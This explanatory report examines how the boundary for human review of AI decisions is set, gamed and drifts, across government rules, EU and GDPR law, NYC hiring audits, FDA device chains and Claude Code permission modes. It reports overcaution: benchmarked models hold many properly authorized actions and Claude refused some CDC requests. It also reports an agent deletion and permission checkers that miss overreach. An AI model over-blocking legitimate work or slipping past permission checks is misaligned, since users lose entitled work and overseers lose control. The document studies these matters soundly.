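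Under the memorandum, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memorandum lists purposes it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude that a particular listed use doesn't meet the definition.

The words "principal basis" leave agencies a lot of discretion. Suppose a caseworker refuses a disability benefit after reading the file and seeing a fraud score of 91. The agency could reasonably call the score the principal basis for the refusal or only one factor among several, and nobody outside the agency has watched the caseworker decide.

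For a high-impact use, the agency must follow minimum practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of these for a specific use after determining in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies report waivers to the budget office and publish summaries of them.

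One agency can therefore classify a system, run it and excuse it from a safeguard. The main outside check is public disclosure, including yearly inventories of AI uses. In the 2024 inventories, which followed an earlier memorandum with similar categories, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227, roughly 13%, as affecting rights or safety. The 2025 template added a separate answer for uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact but that the agency decided were not, so outsiders can now find these exceptions. They still can't tell from a low count of high-impact uses whether an agency runs few risky systems or has classified them too leniently. The inventories also leave out national security systems.

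### Users who write their own rules

Although users are often the least able to predict what a command will do, they know best what they want an agent to do. One way to use that knowledge is to let them set rules in ordinary language before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 people who don't work in software, in the experiment where the first group approved every action by hand.

For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the simulated assistant's 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

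| Who decided | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An automated reviewer, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and about 14 points less than people with the automated reviewer. The 14-point difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

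The rules themselves let through few overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and a participant approved each of the other 133 when the assistant asked. These users could decide in advance, but most left the decision until they were in the middle of a task.

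Choosing "ask" can be sensible when a category is broad, since "never spend money" would also stop the airport taxi that the user had requested. But this doesn't explain the rules on private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, so keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent. Some also changed their minds. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about an overreaching action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24.

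It isn't clear why this group approved more of what it saw. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't show this, because the assistant asked them only about the categories they had marked "ask". Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The day was a simulation with no real money at stake.

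Participants in all three groups felt equally in control. A vendor that asked customers whether they liked writing their own rules could therefore get positive answers even though this design protects them less.

### Models that decide when to stop

Letting an AI model decide spares the user most of these prompts. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests how well models judge when an agent should stop and ask. Each of its 106 scenarios gives the request, the agent's proposed action and the available evidence, and the model must let the action proceed or hold it for review. According to the answer key, 56 of the actions should proceed and 50 should be held.

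Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models let through only 1.0% of dangerous actions (the miss rate) but held 28.1% of properly authorized ones (the false-block rate).

Many scenarios come from real scandals. In one, a benefits agency is about to send 12,400 people notices for debts calculated by averaging incomes, a method its own legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. A matching scenario has a single debt notice for 2,840 Australian dollars, with signed confirmation that it is lawful, that the records support it and that the agency followed due process. Of the 30 combinations, 24 held it too. All 30 also held an increase in a customer's credit limit that had passed its fairness checks.

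The models may be reacting this way because the case resembles a famous scandal, and giving too little weight to the evidence that the risk has gone. The instructions may also be responsible. They were to ask a person when an action was materially risky, with "external", "sensitive" and "costly" as examples, so a model that holds a credit increase could reasonably be following them.

The answer key is also a judgement, made by Serdar and Mertayak. The majority view of three human raters matched it in 87.7% of scenarios. When the models are scored against the raters instead, their false-block rate rises to 41.1% and their miss rate falls to 0.36%. The models still err in the same direction, but their error rates depend on who decides what counts as an error.

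Larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, had the highest accuracy, at 92.8%. The list of models dates from June 2026, so it omits the strongest current ones.

The benchmark's low miss rate may not carry over to real use, because its scenarios give the model the relevant evidence, while a real user may have written only "cancel my job". Anthropic's permission checker missed 17% of real cases of overreach, mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to.

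A model also applies a boundary that someone else wrote. When Claude Code's checker blocks a push, it follows Anthropic's default rules, as modified by the user and the employer. Since few users will read those rules, Anthropic has most of the authority over them in practice.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the American government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought publicly over who should draw the line. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

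The Pentagon's directive allows weapons that select their own targets, subject to senior review unless an exemption applies. Anthropic's contract terms, however, ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, even with senior approval. The disagreement was partly about the future, since Just Security knew of no reports that US forces had deployed offensive weapons of this kind.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law doesn't address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

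The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. His department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a related argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objecting to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

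Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, also accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operations. He later said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A private company would then have been approving individual actions, perhaps in the middle of a battle. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

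Anthropic had the better argument on reliability because it knows how its model fails. Its claim to authority over surveillance was weaker, since it asked for more protection than the law provides and voters can't remove a company's executives. The Pentagon is more accountable for such choices. But limiting the military to "all lawful uses" protects people only as much as the law does, and Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind.

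Anthropic's formal right also gave it little real authority. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the policy. Nor could it alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A maker has more control through training. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

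On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

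Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different procurement laws, with conflicting results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and lacked a valid basis for the designation under the law at issue in that case. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

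On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation under the other law by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that a supplier that openly insists on its contract limits is not the kind of security risk the law covers. The August ruling remained in effect.

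On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (October 2026) reported for DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request.

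Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy a model on its maker's terms, but they differ on what a supplier risks by insisting on those terms. In the California judge's view, Anthropic could refuse and lose the contract, but the government could not punish it for criticising official policy. In the appeals court's view, the Pentagon may also treat the supplier's limits as a reason to exclude it as a security risk, which would make other companies more reluctant to set limits. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

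## How the line is gamed

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public about where the line should be. For a company that dislikes a rule, it is usually easier to present its product so that the rule doesn't seem to apply than to try to change the rule.

Gaming a boundary means changing how a system is described or arranged so that it escapes review while its effect stays the same. Suppose a law requires review of software that ranks job applicants, and a vendor renames its ranking a "suggested reading order". Recruiters still interview the first twenty people on the list, so the same applicants lose out. If the vendor instead removes the ranking and only converts CVs into a standard layout, the software may also escape review, but this isn't gaming because recruiters now have to judge the applicants themselves.

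Wanting to avoid review can be legitimate. Lawmakers exempt low-risk products partly to encourage companies to build them. If a developer lets doctors check its software's recommendations only to avoid device regulation, the doctors can still check them. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, mentions an employer that complied by using automated tools only for jobs outside the city. The employer avoided an audit without subjecting its New York applicants to the tools.

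### Narrow and vague purposes

When a rule depends on a product's intended purpose, the seller writes much of the evidence. The seller can state a purpose that is too narrow, such as "for research only", or too vague, such as "an assistant for busy teams".

The narrow version of this gaming is older than modern AI. American rules let manufacturers sell diagnostic tests labelled "for research use only" without the usual FDA review, and some laboratories used these tests to diagnose patients. In 2013 guidance, the FDA warned that the label would not protect a manufacturer if the circumstances of the sale showed that it intended the test for diagnosis. Advertising claims and technical help for clinical laboratories could both count as evidence.

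Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a provider can't escape the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. If the terms for an AI office assistant forbid using it to evaluate job applicants, but a video on the provider's website shows a manager asking it to pick the best five of 200 CVs, the assistant is still high-risk.

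Vendors also can't avoid the high-risk duties by being vague about what a system is for. If a vendor presents its system as suited to almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. This matters most for general-purpose systems, since almost any chatbot can rank CVs. Their vendors must either accept the high-risk duties or clearly exclude the listed high-risk uses in everything they publish about the product.

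A vendor that consistently excludes high-risk uses stays outside the high-risk class even if some customers ignore the restriction, because the EU AI Act distinguishes intended purpose from foreseeable misuse. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. A company that uses a restricted chatbot to rank job applicants might therefore have to produce technical documents for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. This closes the legal gap, but to enforce the rule, an authority would first have to find out what the company's recruiters were typing into the chatbot.

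None of these rules has faced a real dispute yet, because the duties for listed uses haven't taken effect.

### Systems in which no part decides

The classic example of splitting comes from money laundering. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people with $50,000 to hide made six smaller deposits instead. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. Banks must also add together same-day cash deposits that they know are for the same person.

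A vendor can split a decision in much the same way. Suppose a recruiting system has four agents. The first extracts facts from CVs, the second compares them with the job description, the third lists what each applicant lacks, and the fourth books interviews with the people who lack least. The vendor could describe each agent's work as clerical and claim one of the Article 6(3) exceptions for it. An applicant with many gaps would still be denied an interview, even though no single agent rejects anyone.

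Under the European Commission's draft, linked components count as one system, and lose the exceptions for single modules, if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft applies the same rule to agents that work together through linked actions, so the four recruiting agents would be high-risk as a group. A module can still be exempt if it is separable and doesn't feed into the assessment. For example, a program that books a room after a recruiter has chosen whom to interview would probably be exempt.

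A government might also try to avoid the entries on the EU's list that concern public authorities by giving the work to a contractor. The Act therefore also covers systems used on an authority's behalf, since the risk to people's rights is the same whoever runs the software. But in the Commission's view, an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on its own behalf, so its system does not fall under law enforcement.

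The rule on linked components is harder to apply when the parts come from different sellers. If an employer buys the four agents from four vendors, it may be that no vendor intended them to be combined. The employer would probably take on the provider's duties under Article 25, because it gave the combined system its purpose. But each manual would describe a harmless product, and an authority that read all four would not learn that anyone had connected the agents.

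### A person who only signs

The simplest way to game the line is probably to add a nominal human reviewer, because the software doesn't have to change. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the rule most exposed to this. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

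The right has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

The obvious way around these rules is to have an employee just click "approve", a problem Green raises in criticizing such bans. In guidance first adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

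Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the staff's role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained how well qualified they were to judge.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a subtler arrangement that December. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

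If the court had accepted this argument, Article 22 would have done little for her. The bureau calculated the score automatically but said it decided nothing. The bank, which did decide, could say that an employee had been involved, and it couldn't explain a score the bureau had calculated.

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.
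3. The score itself therefore affects the person significantly.
4. If only the bank's final step counted, companies could get around Article 22 and the person would lose its protection.
5. Calculating the score is therefore an automated decision in its own right when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

There is no sign that SCHUFA and the banks divided the work to escape Article 22. Credit bureaus are much older than the GDPR, and banks have ordinary reasons to buy scores instead of producing them. But the judgment makes dividing the work a much less useful way to escape Article 22, because the company that produces the score can be responsible even if somebody else signs the refusal.

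A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score "draws strongly" on that score, but the court set no minimum refusal rate. A bank that refuses 70% of low scorers, after an employee has looked at each file, could plausibly argue that the score is only one factor.

Later law has mostly changed what people can learn and when full automation is allowed. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This makes nominal review easier to challenge, because a person who knows how a score worked can more easily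 show that nobody looked beyond it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22. Under the proposal as published, a company could treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Companies would have less reason to invent a human reviewer, because more of them could automate openly. The proposal would not change the reasoning in SCHUFA about what counts as a decision.

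Britain rewrote its version of the GDPR in 2025. Under the new law, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and whoever assesses this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This makes it harder to pass off a token reviewer as real human involvement. The law also permits more automated decisions than before, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention, so a human reviewer is required less often. It keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data.

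### New York City's hiring law

The fourth method is to use discretion over whether a rule applies. New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers a great deal of that discretion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

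The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition.

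Two employers with identical software can have different duties. Suppose an employer combines a tool's score with an interviewer's rating, both out of ten, weighting the score 40% and the interview 60%. On a literal reading, the law doesn't cover the tool, because the interview has more weight. But if the interviewer gives everyone a seven or an eight, the interview can separate two candidates by at most 0.6 points, while the score can separate them by up to 4. The software then largely decides who gets the job without anyone having to audit it.

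For the study, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

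*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons why the students found nothing for about 95% of employers. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it had chosen not to publish. It might send its notices by email or post, or have put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Some of these reasons are violations and others are legal, so the data don't show that all of these employers were breaking the law. The study uses the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which reason applies. Researchers can count the employers that comply visibly, but they don't know how many the law requires to comply.

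When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to check the results, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right. One employer in the study had posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed its tool was not covered.

Employers also have a reason to keep quiet that has little to do with the city's fines. The law requires an audit but not a good result. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If half of male applicants advance and 38% of female applicants do, the ratio for women is 0.76. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, so an employer that posts one may be providing evidence for people who want to sue.

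The published audits look as they would if employers were hiding bad results. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. None of this proves concealment, but it makes the published ratios a poor guide to the tools in use.

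In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

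All 32 companies had already identified themselves by publishing bias audits. The comparison shows that the city checked them poorly, but it doesn't cover the much larger number of companies that had published none. Because the system relied on complaints, the city was probably less likely to catch a company that ignored the law altogether than one that published a flawed audit.

It isn't clear how far the city could have pursued the silent employers. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the city rarely uses it. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and loses most of them wouldn't see much evidence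 even if violations were widespread.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It will route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations could show how much a recruiter relies on a score, which no document on a website can. But it refused to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, and declined to study why so few people complain.

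That position may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at the department, whose commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors would help, but employers would still be the first to judge whether the law covers them.

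### What each test costs to enforce

New York's rule and the SCHUFA judgment both depend on how much people rely on a score, but that test worked far better in the SCHUFA case. The wording of a test seems to matter less than who applies it and what evidence they can get. In New York, each employer applied the test to itself and didn't have to publish the answer. In the SCHUFA case, a woman who knew she had a score asked for an explanation, and a court then established how banks treated low scores.

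A test of **stated purpose** is the easiest to enforce. An official can read a product's manual and website in a day, before anyone has used it, and a promise of human review doesn't change the result of the test. The official won't see what a salesperson tells a customer in a private meeting, or what the customer does with the product afterwards.

Testing how much staff actually rely on the AI is a more direct check, but it takes much more time. Suppose a bank's staff follow a credit score in 95% of cases. They may be copying it, or the score may be good enough that careful people usually agree with it. To find out, an inspector could have staff judge some applications before they see the score, or plant wrong scores and count how many the staff catch. Testing 400 applications at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours of staff time at a single bank. A bank could also game the test by telling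 staff to overturn one score in twenty, choosing the smallest loans where possible.

A test of observed effect is the hardest to evade, because renaming a tool or adding a clerk who approves everything doesn't change the selection rates. But somebody has to collect the data, and the results come only after the tool has affected people. Results for small groups are also less reliable. If an unbiased tool advances half of all applicants, a group of 20 will have an impact ratio below 0.8 about 13% of the time by chance. New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and auditors omitted a fifth of the ratios from the published audits for this reason. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, which can hide a bad result at one company.

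An effect test also detects only the effect it measures. Software that rejected applicants at random, for example, would have excellent impact ratios. Effect tests are unsuited to rare disasters, such as an attack on the wrong target, because enough of them would have to happen before the effect could be measured.

It is probably best to use stated purpose to decide who must register, then check reliance and effects in a sample of those who have. This works only if companies that claim to be outside the rule must register too. The EU requires that of providers that use an Article 6(3) exception, but not of those that conclude their product isn't on the list. New York doesn't require it of anyone. A one-page public statement from each employer, naming its hiring software and explaining why the law does or doesn't apply, would cost little. With those statements, the students could have distinguished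 employers that had no tool from those that had decided theirs didn't count, and the city would have had a list of claims to check.

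## How the line drifts

A public statement about hiring software describes what an employer does at the time of writing. Suppose an employer states in January that its recruiters read every application and use the software's score only as a check. Applications double over the spring, and by autumn the recruiters open only the files with high scores. The software's score now largely determines who gets an interview, although nobody at the company chose that and the statement on its website hasn't changed.

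Drift here means a change in what people review in practice without anyone deciding to move the boundary. Unlike gaming, it can happen when nobody wants to escape review. In open revision, by contrast, someone with the authority to move the boundary does so publicly. The EU did this when it postponed its duties for high-risk systems, as did the FDA when it relaxed its guidance on decision support in January 2026. Opponents could see what had changed and whom to complain to, but the job applicants in the example have no such decision to complain about.

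Boundaries drift in at least three ways. Users loosen their own settings, makers change a product that keeps its old classification, and vendors change the default settings.

### Users loosen their settings

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests forty times a day and asks permission each time. The developer gets tired of the prompts and, to let the tests run, adds a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". But a Python script can also delete a folder or upload a file, so the rule lets through most of what the prompts were meant to catch.

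By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule like the one for Python, which allows nearly as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to justify a new default, so it had a reason to stress them, but they record people's actual settings rather than self-reports.

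A permission can also remain in force after the reason for giving it is gone. According to The Prompt Shelf, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, telling the agent not to ask again about a shell command approves that command permanently for the project, while approval to edit files lapses when the session ends. A developer who approves a command in a hurry may still be allowing it a year later.

People seem to move in the same direction as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

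Anthropic attributes this mainly to trust that builds gradually. In its view, people who have watched the agent succeed stop approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. Data from its own staff fit that account. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The other reading is that people got tired of prompts. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and the same may happen over months. The rise in interruptions is weak evidence against this, because people who no longer get prompts can stop an action only by interrupting. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic itself said in August, when it was arguing for the new default, that users' high approval rate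 suggested many of them were clicking through prompts by reflex.

Both readings are probably true of some users, but the breadth of the rules suggests convenience. A developer who had learned to trust the agent with tests could allow only the test command, whereas allowing every Python script isn't a judgement about any particular kind of action. Comparing new users with experienced ones is also difficult because people who distrust the agent may stop using it, leaving more trusting people in the experienced group. To settle the question, someone would have to plant harmful actions and check whether experienced users interrupt them more often than harmless ones.

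Even well-timed interruptions are oversight, not sign-off. They work for a refactoring that goes wrong over twenty minutes, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. In a sample of almost a million actions that other companies' agents took through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. In the same data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to check. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks.

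### Products change under the same label

American medical devices can drift even though the FDA reviews each one. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found 1,247 devices on the FDA's list of AI products in December 2025. About 94% of them had reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the choice of predicate establishes the new product's classification, the special requirements it must meet and the evidence the manufacturer needs.

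A device that has gone through this procedure can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up. In an invented example, a program finds 94% of tumours, and a successor counts as equivalent if its detection rate is at most two percentage points lower. If each new device uses the previous one as its predicate and loses the full two points, the tenth successor finds only 74%, even though no single review approved a loss of more than two points.

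The task can change along the chain as well. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of those devices originated from devices without AI in the first generation. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next, which the study described as a safety concern. Devices without AI were still serving as predicates in 2024, when they made up 50 of the 141 different main predicates for AI devices cleared through 510(k), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

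The FDA may still examine a device closely when its predicate is distant. *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counted 85 devices whose predicate was meant for a different region of the body. The FDA repeatedly asked those manufacturers to show how well the software performed in the new region, so reviewers seem to notice large differences. Predicates meant for a different organ in the same region are far more common, but Innolitics did not count them.

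The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. That is mildly reassuring, but a recall requires somebody to notice a problem, and many devices start without a good measure of how well they work. Hayes (2025) reported on an analysis of 903 AI devices, of which only 505 had clinical performance studies available at the time of clearance. Without a measure of how well the first device in a chain worked with patients, nobody can tell how much worse a later one performs.

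Marketing can also drift from what the FDA reviewed. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the advertising for 119 devices with the public summaries of their clearances. It classed 12.6% as discrepant, including devices sold as having AI that the clearance didn't cover. Some companies may be gaming the rules, but discrepancies could also arise because the marketing describes a device's latest version while the clearance describes an older one.

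Manufacturers also update devices after clearance. An update generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer makes that judgement first. Fifty updates could each fall below the threshold and together produce a very different product. In its guidance, the FDA therefore tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version it last cleared, rather than with the previous update.

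AI software makes this harder because its makers may want to retrain it often. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without returning for approval.

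For example, the maker of a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in the brain might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the blockages in a fixed set of test scans. Retraining it to look for bleeding would fall outside the plan. The fixed threshold prevents the gradual loss in the tumour example because every version has to meet the same standard, no matter how well the previous one did.

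Congress also specified that a later product may use as its predicate only the version that the FDA cleared, not one that the manufacturer has since changed under a plan. But the plans don't stop a chain of separately cleared devices from drifting, and they depend on manufacturers testing their own devices honestly. A fixed set of scans can also become a poor guide to how a device performs if the patients or the scanners change.

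Coding agents change much faster while keeping the same name. A company that approved Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 may not know that the mode now allows pushes straight to a project's main version. Soldani warns that three-month-old advice about Claude Code can be the opposite of correct.

### The default moves

In 2026, Anthropic also changed which mode Claude Code starts in, as its announcements and documentation record.

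| Date in 2026 | What a new Claude Code session did by default |
|---|---|
| March | Asked the user before every file change and shell command. Auto mode was an optional preview. |
| 14 August | Started in auto mode on individual and team subscriptions. Large companies and cloud customers still had to choose it. |
| By 12 November | Started in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. |

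In eight months, the default changed from a person approving most actions to a permission checker approving them. But Anthropic kept the old default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and administrators elsewhere can turn auto mode off.

The change probably makes users safer if they had stopped checking prompts, and less safe if they had been reading each one carefully and don't switch back. People who had already chosen a starting mode kept it, including some who had chosen to bypass the checks, though many were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that the checker still lets some dangerous commands through.

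Two smaller changes attracted less attention. When a user in manual mode is asked to approve a shell command, one option is now to approve it and switch the whole session to auto mode. This offers the looser setting when the user is most annoyed by the stricter one. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's February study had described such stops as an important kind of oversight, and found that on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

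Anthropic changed the default openly. It announced the change a week ahead, published its evidence and showed users a notice. But suppose a bank adopted a policy in April that a developer must approve every command its coding agent runs. Nobody at the bank wrote this into the software's settings, because the software already worked that way. Anthropic promised to email the administrators of large customers before changing their default. If the bank's administrator reads the email and either restores manual mode or gets the policy changed, the bank has made a decision. If the administrator misses the email, developers will stop approving every command even though the bank's policy still requires it.

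The second outcome is drift because nobody responsible for the bank's boundary decided to move it, even though the vendor made its own decision openly. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it can't know every customer's policies and that it gave notice. The bank should have fixed the setting itself. But the bank's account holders weren't told and have no setting to change, so they depend on the bank to notice what its vendor has done.

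### Amazon after its outages

Boundaries also tighten, often after a public accident. Amazon did this at least once in 2026, though news reports and the company differ on how far it went.

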